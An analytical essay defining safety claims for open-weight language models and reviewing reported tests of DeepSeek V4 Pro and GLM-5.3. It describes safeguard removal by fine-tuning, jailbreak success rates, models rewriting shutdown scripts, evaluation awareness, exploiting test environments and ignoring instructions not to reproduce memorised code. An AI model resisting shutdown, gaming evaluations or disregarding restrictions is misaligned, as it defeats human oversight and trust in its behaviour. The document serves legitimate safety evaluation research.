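# What it means to call an open-weight language model "safe"

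## Four claims behind the word "safe"

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States, have all released such models. People often call them "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" because developers usually keep the training code and data private. Open release lets researchers examine a model's internals, organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines, and small teams adapt models they could not have afforded to train. The best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

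When someone calls an open-weight model safe, it is often unclear whether they mean the downloaded file running on its own, a service that a company sells with filters around the model, or a version that somebody else has retrained until it hardly refuses anything. These arrangements behave differently, and a good test result for one may be very weak evidence about another. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines safety as a property of an AI system, which is a model combined with other components such as a chat interface. A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Under this definition, a developer who releases weights is releasing a component that other people will use to build many systems, rather than a system.

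### What a developer releases

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt the model to a task or change how it responds. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples that teach the model to decline harmful requests.

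Refusal training changes the same weights that store everything else the model has learned, so any copy of the weights includes its effects. The checkpoint is the exact file of weights that the developer uploads, and behaviour such as refusal is its built-in safeguard. A derivative is any model that someone makes from the checkpoint, whether by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, compressing it or editing its weights directly.

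Guardrails are protections outside the weights. A company that runs a chatbot may use one filter to catch dangerous questions before they reach the model and another to catch dangerous answers before they reach the user. It may also add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and watch accounts for patterns of abuse.

The downloaded weights do not include these protections. Some developers publish a filter alongside the checkpoint, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as trivial for a user to disable. The UK AI Security Institute agrees in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but still recommends them. Optional filters prevent accidents, stop unskilled users, and give integrators (the people and organisations that build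 products on a downloaded model) something ready-made to install.

The developer can also no longer see what people do with the model. The operator of a hosted service can limit how fast a customer sends requests, investigate a suspicious account and close it. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy.

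The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back for its users. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but copies elsewhere keep working. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

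Anyone who has the file can also change it. In earlier experiments that Toh and Jain review, undoing the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took less than $200 of computing.

### The claims, in words and in notation

Let w be the checkpoint and Q a stated set of inputs. The harm rate H(w, Q) is the share of inputs in Q to which w responds harmfully, as judged by an agreed method. Let t be the highest harm rate that the person or organization making the claim will accept. G[w] is the service made by putting w inside guardrails G. Reach(w, B) is the set of all derivatives an attacker could make from w with an attack budget B of data, computing power, skill and money. D is a list of duties for integrators.

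| Claim | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Default-behaviour claim | The unmodified checkpoint, run without guardrails, rarely does harm on a stated set of inputs | H(w, Q) ≤ t |
| Guarded-deployment claim | A specified service, consisting of the checkpoint and named guardrails, rarely does harm | H(G[w], Q) ≤ t |
| Modification claim | No derivative that an attacker could make within a stated budget is dangerous | the maximum of H(v, Q) over all v in Reach(w, B) is ≤ t |
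| Integrator claim | Products built on the checkpoint are safe if integrators carry out stated duties | H(P, Q) ≤ t for every product P built on w whose makers carry out D |

The default-behaviour claim is the easiest to test, since testing it requires only the model file and a list of prompts, and it is the one evaluators tend to test. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) complain in *TamperBench* that safety researchers often examine only the original model and so overestimate how well its safeguards will last.

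A guarded-deployment claim is about a service, so it lapses when the service changes. If the operator replaces a filter, G changes and the old measurement no longer applies. The measurement also doesn't apply to a second company's service that hosts the same checkpoint behind its own filters.

The modification claim has had a fairly exact form since *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). There, the defender releases weights that do well on a safety measure, and an adversary with full access to them tries to lower the score with a limited amount of compute, for instance 500 steps of further training. The limit is necessary because, as Casper and colleagues note, anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Without a limit, the claim is false of every model whose safeguards suppress something harmful. An attacker with a large fraction of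 the compute used for pre-training could simply train a model without safeguards, so the interesting budgets are smaller than that, and small differences between them can matter a good deal. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) recalls old advice from research on adversarial attacks to double the number of attempts and check that success does not rise. Few realistic attackers are able to make 100 attempts but not 1,000.

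Some release policies already rest on this claim. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint document of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. It would allow full release only if the remaining risk is acceptable both for the base model and for modified versions that others may make, including maliciously retrained ones. It asks developers to consider a range of possible variants, whereas the developer of a hosted service can consider just one.

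The integrator claim is closest to how engineers in older industries think. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for assessing a product where it is used and "upstream" for assessing a general-purpose model before anyone has settled what it is for. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on the force it can apply to frail people, while the same robot in a factory may chiefly need a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they come near. Car makers use the term "safety element out of context" for a part that engineers assess before they know which vehicle it will go into, and a checkpoint released with a list of duties resembles such a part.

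McDermid and colleagues have found the approach difficult even for an electric motor, because the analysis has to cover every arrangement in which a car might use it. A language model has many more uses than a motor. Strictly, the Q in the integrator claim should be labelled by product, because a tutoring app and a legal assistant receive different questions and can do different kinds of damage. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions make no sense for a model apart from its context. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* disputes this view.

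### Which claims imply which

If the harm measure, the inputs Q and the threshold t are the same throughout, the modification claim implies the default-behaviour claim. Leaving the model unchanged uses none of the budget, so w belongs to Reach(w, B) for any B, and the maximum harm over that set is at least the harm for w. By the same reasoning, a modification claim for one budget implies the claim for any smaller budget.

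The supposition matters because the claims can concern different harms. A team that shows no affordable derivative can help much with a biological weapon has shown nothing about how often the checkpoint encourages self-harm.

A checkpoint that refuses harmful requests can still have derivatives that comply, and there is good evidence that the gap is wide. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of modification and scored the results from 0 to 1 for how fully they complied with harmful requests. They counted only derivatives that had lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a compliant model that has lost most of its knowledge poses little threat. All 21 models, including five versions that other researchers had hardened against attack, had at least one derivative that scored above 0.74. The models were small, at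 most 8 billion parameters, and the score measures willingness to answer more than the damage an answer could do. Even so, the result clearly refutes the inference from "the checkpoint refuses" to "its derivatives refuse".

Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious modification from accidental modification, in which a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. An integrator who adapts a well-behaved checkpoint to customer service may therefore end up with a worse-behaved model, so a default-behaviour result does not establish the integrator claim either.

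A guarded-deployment result implies nothing about the bare checkpoint. If a filter blocks every answer, the service's harm rate is zero for any checkpoint w, including one that would answer every request. Real filters are more selective, but a very good one can still keep the service's harm rate low when the model behind it is very bad.

Inferring a service's safety from the checkpoint's is a little more reliable than the reverse. A guardrail that only removes answers cannot add harmful ones, so a checkpoint that passes on its own also passes with such a filter. But commercial services usually also give the model tools and permissions, such as access to the web, a place to run code or authority to send email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of elevated risks where agents can act on the web without limitation, and Toh and Jain hold that autonomy multiplies the consequences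 of any single misuse or malfunction. A mistake that would only produce bad text in a chat window may delete a company's files if the model has access to them. So the guarded service usually has a lower harm rate than the bare checkpoint, but it can have a higher one.

The integrator claim is easy to misread because it is conditional. It covers only integrators who fulfil their duties, so it would be true but useless if none did. Even a proven modification claim would not establish the integrator claim, because an integrator may spend far more on retraining than the attacker's budget B allows, and the finished product may have tools that nobody tested.

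### Jailbreaks and modifications

The meaning of the default-behaviour claim depends on which inputs are in Q. They may be ordinary inputs, such as a sample of typical user requests together with some plainly worded harmful ones, or they may be jailbreaks, which are inputs written to defeat the model's refusals. A model can do well on ordinary inputs and badly on jailbreaks, so a claim that does not specify which of them it covers is incomplete.

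Unlike a modification, a jailbreak changes the model's input and leaves its weights as they were, so in the notation above it alters Q and keeps w. It also works on closed models, where the attacker can only enter text. A modification replaces w with a different model, which may then comply with a plainly worded harmful request. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that defending against modification is strictly harder than defending against jailbreaks.

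A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to elicit it, and its propensity is what it tends to do without that effort. Refusal training mainly changes propensity, so the capability usually remains in the weights, where a later modification can bring it out.

Some developers have also tried to remove the capability itself, but in one experiment, modifying the model recovered far more of it than prompting did. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. They applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge, and then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of modification. The unlearning method with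 the best overall score lowered the test result to 26%. The strongest prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the strongest modification raised it to 66%. An evaluator who used only prompts would reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Prompt testing has another weakness, which affects closed models too. An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs (there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads, than particles in the known universe), so the worst behaviour found is a lower bound on how badly the model can behave. Che and colleagues found that, across their unlearned models, the success of fine-tuning attacks correlated with that of prompt attacks and generally exceeded it. An evaluator can therefore fine-tune a model to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might achieve. This pattern comes from one set of small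 models, and it is not logically guaranteed to hold.

Tse and colleagues describe simulated modification as providing "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour. The experiment suggests this is roughly right for jailbreaks, but it is too generous for modifications. Each derivative an evaluator builds is only one member of Reach(w, B), and the team may not have thought of the most dangerous one. A single bad derivative refutes the modification claim, but failing to find one supports the claim only to the extent that the searchers matched the skill and funding of the attacker they had in mind.

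### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose people send 1,000,000 harmful requests to three versions of one open-weight model. Most go to a guarded service, some to the plain checkpoint, and a few to a modified copy posted online. In the right-hand half of the table, a tenth of the requests to the guarded service and to the plain checkpoint have moved to the modified copy.

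| | Share answered | Requests at first | Harmful answers at first | Requests after the move | Harmful answers after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded service | 1% | 900,000 | 9,000 | 810,000 | 8,100 |
| Plain checkpoint | 5% | 90,000 | 4,500 | 81,000 | 4,050 |
| Modified copy | 95% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 109,000 | 103,550 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 23,000 | 1,000,000 | 115,700 |

At first the modified copy receives 1% of the requests and gives about 41% of the harmful answers (9,500 of 23,000). The operator of the guarded service can truthfully report a harm rate of 1%, and someone who tests the download can report 5%. The average over all traffic is 2.3%. A reader who saw only these three rates would have no reason to suspect that the modified copy's rate is 95%.

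People who mean harm have every reason to choose the version that will help them, but this first calculation assumes that a sender's purpose doesn't affect which version they use. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* includes deliberate choice in its threat model, which assumes that bad actors can use open-weight models without safety guardrails alongside stronger closed ones. Once a tenth of the senders have switched to the modified copy, harmful answers rise about fivefold, to 115,700, even though all three harm rates stay the same. The modified copy supplies nearly 90% of those answers.

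Better guardrails also become less valuable. A flawless filter on the guarded service would have prevented 39% of the harmful answers before the move, but would prevent 7% after it.

Switching takes little skill. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and observe that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one of them. A professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result, after which an ordinary user only needs to download it. The budget B should therefore be that of the most capable actor likely to share the product. Such sharing is common, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

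The example counts all harmful answers equally, although most would lead to nothing and a few might matter enormously. It also leaves out the quality of the answers. If the open-weight model is much weaker than the closed ones, 100,000 of its answers may be less useful to a criminal than a handful from a better model.

### What a complete claim states

The forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares language models with metal rods. An engineer rates a rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, and a test can then show that the rod fails to meet that rating. The post concludes that a model released without such a standard is unsafe. One commenter objects that a rod is equally strong whether or not a standard exists. That seems right, but without a standard nobody can find out whether the rod is fit for a given purpose, and the same holds for a checkpoint.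 Anyone who calls an open-weight model safe has to settle five matters.

1. Which artefact: the checkpoint, a named service, the derivatives within an attacker's reach, or products whose makers carry out stated duties.
2. Which harm, on which inputs, with what method of judging it and what threshold. Jailbreaks are either in or out.
3. Which actor. A curious teenager, a careless integrator and a state laboratory pose different problems.
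4. Which budget. For a modification this means data, computing power, skill and money; for a jailbreak it may be no more than the number of attempts.
5. Compared with what: no AI at all, the best closed service, or the models and tools that are already public, in which case the claim is about marginal risk, the risk that this release adds.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or state them inconsistently. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes of the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The attributes are technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Specifying them early also prevents evaluators from seeing the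 results and then choosing an attacker that the model happened to withstand.

A complete modification claim might read, "Five skilled engineers with no training in biology, given this checkpoint, $50,000 and three months, cannot produce a derivative that scores higher on a named test of laboratory troubleshooting than the best open-weight model public on the day of release." This claim is long and covers only one of many kinds of harm, but another team with the same checkpoint and budget could try to disprove it.

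## DeepSeek V4 Pro: the same weights tested with and without guardrails

In November 2026 Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model, with and without guardrails. DeepSeek released the weights on 13 August, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026). Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives figures for two of the four claims about this model, the default-behaviour claim and the guarded-deployment claim. Testing the same weights both ways helps separate the effect of the guardrails from the effect of the model, which a comparison between one company's download and another company's hosted service could not do.

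### How Concordia AI ran the assessment

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) quotes Cheng Yuan, a manager at Concordia AI, as saying that such independence is important for trust in the results. These terms rule out the crudest kinds of interference. An evaluator that hopes for further commissions may still have some reason to be lenient with a client, but several of the published findings were probably unwelcome to DeepSeek.

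Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and propensity, and 7 of resistance to attack. The five areas of risk are offensive hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control covers a model's ability and tendency to escape human oversight, for example by copying itself or preventing its own shutdown. For comparison, the evaluators tested V4 Pro 0424 (the April version), two other Chinese open-weight models (GLM-5.3 from Z.AI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI) and one closed American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

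The evaluators did all of this as black-box testing through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They sent text to a model on a server and read its replies, without seeing or changing the weights. Strictly speaking, the unguarded figures describe a hosted copy. They apply to the checkpoint only if the server ran the released weights and added no filter or system prompt of its own. That assumption is reasonable, but testing a downloaded copy would have made it unnecessary.

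### The shutdown test

In a shutdown test, the model works on a computer task while a script on the same machine is due to switch it off. A well-behaved model lets the script run. V4 Pro rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. If Q is the set of relevant cases, H(w, Q) = 0.40 and H(G[w], Q) = 0.12, so the guardrails cut the rate by 70%. The 40% figure soon reached headlines such as Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026).

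Whether either figure counts as safe depends on the threshold t. If t is from 12% to just under 40%, the guarded service passes and the bare checkpoint fails. At 10%, which is already a generous threshold for shutdown tampering, both fail.

How confident we can be in the gap depends on the number of cases. With 50 cases per condition, the usual 95% intervals would be about 28% to 54% without guardrails and 6% to 24% with them, and the guardrails would clearly have helped. With 25 cases per condition, the intervals would widen to about 23% to 59% and 4% to 30%. The guardrails would probably still have helped, but it would be hard to say by how much.

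A filter that looks for dangerous questions would do little in this test, because nobody asks the model anything dangerous. Guardrails that monitor or limit the model's actions could help, as could instructions that tell it to accept shutdown. A plain instruction can have a large effect. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, tested a related DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure was 2%.

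Fangcun AI took no money or special access from DeepSeek, so its result offers some reassurance that Concordia AI's commissioned result was not an anomaly. However, the models and tests differed, and it may be a coincidence that 39% and 40% are so close. The drop to 2% is more useful to an integrator because it suggests that a sentence in the system prompt could bring much of the benefit with almost no effort, although anyone with a downloaded copy can delete that sentence.

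A more serious difficulty is that V4 Pro often recognised that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Concordia AI found this frequently in the logs for some benchmarks, including the one for shutdown resistance, and advises caution in interpreting those results. Chow (2026) had already reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that an earlier version of V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

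Awareness of being tested also depends on how obvious the test is. The Chinese article *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (新智元, 2026) reports that Fangcun AI's model showed this awareness in 77% to 95% of runs when the scenario contained a plain safety conflict, and in 25% to 67% when the evaluators presented the task as ordinary engineering or research.

Suspicion of being tested could bias the 40% in either direction. A model that suspects a safety test may behave better than usual, so the rate in ordinary use would be higher. It may also treat a fictional off switch as part of a puzzle and rewrite a script that it would leave alone in a real office, which would inflate the test rate. The gap between the guarded and unguarded rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone if the model suspected a test equally often in both conditions. That may not be true if the guardrails included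 instructions that the model could read, since these could be another clue that it was being tested.

### Safety scores under jailbreaks

Concordia AI measured resistance to jailbreaks with a safety score out of 100, where higher is safer. It used adaptive attacks, which the attacker keeps revising in response to what the model does. These attacks lowered V4 Pro's score by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology.

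The two ranges measure different things. Let S be the safety score, Q₀ a set of requests without jailbreaks and Q₁ the same requests with them. Assuming that the drops belong to the unguarded model, which is the natural reading:

- Drop under attack = S(w, Q₀) − S(w, Q₁), roughly 40 to 65 points
- Gain from guardrails = S(G[w], Q₁) − S(w, Q₁), 18.2 to 47.3 points

The drop comes from changing the inputs to the same model, while the gain comes from changing the system and keeping the inputs the same. The endpoints of one range can't be subtracted from those of the other, because the area with the smallest drop may not have the largest gain.

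Even an area that scored a perfect 100 without an attack would have scored only about 35 to 60 under attack. In the area where guardrails helped least, they restored 18.2 of the at least 40 or so points lost. The guarded service under attack therefore still scored at least about 20 points below the bare model without an attack. In biology, the guardrails may have restored all the lost points or left as many as 18 unrecovered.

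How much the gain would matter in practice depends on whether the attackers could also adapt to the guardrails. If they revised their attacks against the bare model and only then tried them on the guarded service, the test was easier to withstand than a persistent real attacker, who would also work on getting past the guardrails.

### Whose guardrails, and which comparison

Anyone who makes a safety claim about a guarded deployment has to specify the guardrails. Concordia AI mentions "additional guardrails" and a "guarded API" in its summary of the assessment but doesn't say who made or ran them, while ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) calls them "provider-side". If they are DeepSeek's own, the 12% describes DeepSeek's service, and a company that downloads the weights gets none of that protection. If Concordia AI assembled them for the test, the 12% describes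 a service that perhaps no customer has used, although an integrator might be able to copy it. Either way, the figure doesn't apply to the copy that NVIDIA hosts under its own terms. According to ChinaTechNews, a later DeepSeek policy, from December, requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights.

The same uncertainty affects the most favourable finding, that V4 Pro with guardrails on performed at least as well on safety as the comparable open-weight models in the assessment. Concordia AI does not make clear in the summary whether GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also had guardrails. If they did, the finding compares three services, but if they didn't, it compares one service with two models without guardrails, and a good filter could have put V4 Pro level or ahead whatever the quality of its weights. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which model an integrator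 should download.

The assessment doesn't support a modification claim either, because testers who reach a model through an ordinary API cannot retrain it, and Concordia AI mentions no fine-tuning. The experiments by Hossain and colleagues give good reason to expect that some derivative of V4 Pro would comply with requests that the original refuses. The models in those experiments were far smaller, though, so retraining V4 Pro would cost more. In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues ask for other evidence in addition to black-box testing before a full release.

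### FAR.AI's test of the April version

Six months earlier, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of the American research group FAR.AI had tested the April version of V4 Pro with harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model blocked 100% of direct requests, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area.

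Struppek and colleagues carried out the three attacks themselves, but they describe the attackers as low-skill because the attacks require only 15 minutes to two and a half hours of effort and no advanced knowledge of machine learning. The quickest attack was already public. Someone had made it for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

This result bears mainly on the default-behaviour claim. The researchers changed no weights, yet the harm rate is 0 when Q contains only direct requests and at least 98% when it contains these jailbreaks. A developer could truthfully report the first number and an evaluator the second, and a reader told only that the model is "safe" would not know which to expect.

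Struppek and colleagues tested the model through DeepSeek's official API, so their result is evidence against the guarded-deployment claim for that API in May, as well as against the default-behaviour claim. They describe their target as the model's built-in safeguards, but any filters on the API evidently failed to block the answers. Because filters only remove answers, the weights alone would presumably have produced these too.

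FAR.AI tested no derivative of V4 Pro, so this was not a test of modification, though readers might take it for one because the model is open-weight and the safeguards failed. The result still matters for the modification claim, which also covers the unmodified checkpoint. If Q includes the jailbreaks, the claim fails even without retraining. An attacker also has less reason to retrain a model when a published jailbreak already works on it.

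Open weights matter more once a jailbreak is known. DeepSeek can block the jailbreak on its own API, and it can release a better checkpoint, as it did in August. But existing copies of the April checkpoint don't change, and Struppek and colleagues warn that a shared jailbreak can keep working on them indefinitely.

Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer than April's. Comparing FAR.AI's attack success rates with Concordia AI's score drops can't show how much resistance to jailbreaks improved, because the two teams used different measures and different attacks on different versions. Stan reports Concordia AI's warning that the gains depend on safeguards that skilled attackers can get around.

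### Whether a less capable model is a lower risk

Concordia AI concludes that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk. V4 Pro 0813 was behind the best closed models and the best open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a person find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Le Monde Informatique adds that it was limited in complex scenarios requiring a long series of actions. In biology, it exceeded human baselines on selected benchmarks, and it may make some laboratory troubleshooting easier for people without the relevant knowledge. The tests did not establish that it could help with every stage of developing a weapon.

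A weaker model can be riskier than a stronger one if it refuses fewer malicious requests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the harm from 1,000 malicious requests equals the number answered multiplied by the usefulness of each answer. If a strong closed service answers 2% of them with a usefulness of 1, the harm is 20. If a weaker model without guardrails answers 80% with a usefulness of 0.5, the harm is 400. The two would be equal only if the weaker model's answers were one-fortieth as useful as the stronger one's.

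This assumes that a half-useful answer does half the harm. That is fairly plausible for routine hacking, where an attacker can try something, see that it fails and ask again. It is doubtful for a biological weapon, because help that fails at one essential stage may be almost useless. A model that cannot help with that stage may pose little risk, even if it answers willingly. Concordia AI's conclusion is therefore more persuasive for cyberattacks than for biology.

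CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, tested the April V4 Pro on benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its own technical report. On some of them, including one for cybersecurity, the model did worse than DeepSeek's report of near parity with leading American models would suggest. But Struppek and colleagues got the same model to answer nearly every harmful request, and it kept almost all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. CAISI also found V4 cheaper than other models of similar capability, so an attacker can make more attempts for the same money.

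The manipulation tests in the November assessment support the same conclusion. V4 Pro 0813 was worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more inclined than its predecessor to avoid persuasion on harmful topics, though still clearly less so than the other models, a difference that a test of skill alone would not have shown.

The capability scores could be too low or too high. A model that refuses hazardous questions scores below its real capability, which an attacker can use by removing the refusals. Concordia AI also noticed that V4 Pro tended to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, which could inflate its scores. The evaluators audited their logs for both and found few exact shortcuts.

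Because Concordia AI's conclusion includes the word "necessarily", one example is enough to make it true, and the evidence from V4 Pro makes it quite credible. But none of these teams measured deployment risk directly, which would require estimating how many people try to misuse the model and how many of them could have got equally good help elsewhere. Stronger open-weight models already existed, so the marginal risk of releasing V4 Pro 0813 may have been small even if its deployment risk was considerable.

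All three of the following sentences about V4 Pro 0813 are true.

1. Without guardrails it is not safe to trust with its own off switch, since it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant test cases.
2. Behind the guardrails in Concordia AI's tests, it is at least as safe, by their scores, as the comparable open-weight models in the same assessment.
3. Black-box tests of the original model cannot establish whether it is safe in the hands of someone who retrains it.

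## GLM-5.3: a downloadable model compared with guarded closed services

Concordia AI kept V4 Pro's weights the same and changed only the guardrails. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared models that differed in both weights and guardrails. It tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". That could be a criticism of how Z.ai trained the model, of how it runs its own service, or of its decision to publish the weights at all.

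### What Z.ai released

On 14 August, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing. During that time, only selected security partners had access. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

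Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusal training came with the downloaded weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws.

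### How capable the model is

An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave access only to trusted defenders, because it expected criminals to misuse such a model.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a test of developing complete exploits from a given vulnerability. If both models had 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of them and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's, so the result doesn't show which model is better. But ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so Anthropic may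 have reached 410 by counting ten attempts at each. In that case, the attempts may not have been independent, and the result is weaker evidence about other vulnerabilities than 410 separate problems would be.

Mythos Preview built 56 exploits, which it could hardly have done with filters blocking such work. This part of Anthropic's study therefore compares the abilities of two models when guardrails do little to limit either one.

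CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks, but around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Four months is also roughly the time between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index and finds a longer lag.

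In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from its own benchmark. In each, a model has to plan and carry out an attack on a simulated network in several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical.

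GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 tasks. Its harm rate on this set was 100% if harm means agreeing to attack, or 23% if it means completing the attack at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular used the officially released checkpoint, so these results are direct evidence about the model's default behaviour. How bad they look depends partly on how Irregular worded the tasks, because companies pay security professionals to attack their own networks, and a well-trained model might reasonably agree to help with what looks like an authorised exercise.

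Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, the model drew partly on code it remembered from training. Its capability scores may therefore overstate how well it would do on private software it has never seen. Irregular has observed the same effect in closed models, so this doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison with them.

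In a further test, the researchers explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. Integrators often rely on written instructions to limit what a model does, so Irregular advises them to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. Such testing could well be one of the duties in an integrator claim.

### What "without meaningful safeguards" could mean

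If the phrase refers to built-in safeguards, it must mean that they are weak rather than absent, because Anthropic's testers found some to bypass. At the lower end of the testers' range, the safeguards held 36% of the time. That would give little protection on a downloaded copy, where an attacker can keep trying unobserved. If each attempt is independent, the chance that three in a row fail is 0.36³, or about 5%. The same 36% would protect more on a monitored service, because each failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice the account and close it.

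The phrase could also refer to the guardrails on Z.ai's own service. Anthropic's bypass rates are evidence about those guardrails only if the attacks went through Z.ai's API with its screening and monitoring switched on, and the study's opening summary doesn't specify whether they did. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) mentions that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. That figure doesn't show that the attacks went through the API, because a team running a downloaded copy could also calculate its costs from the API's price list.

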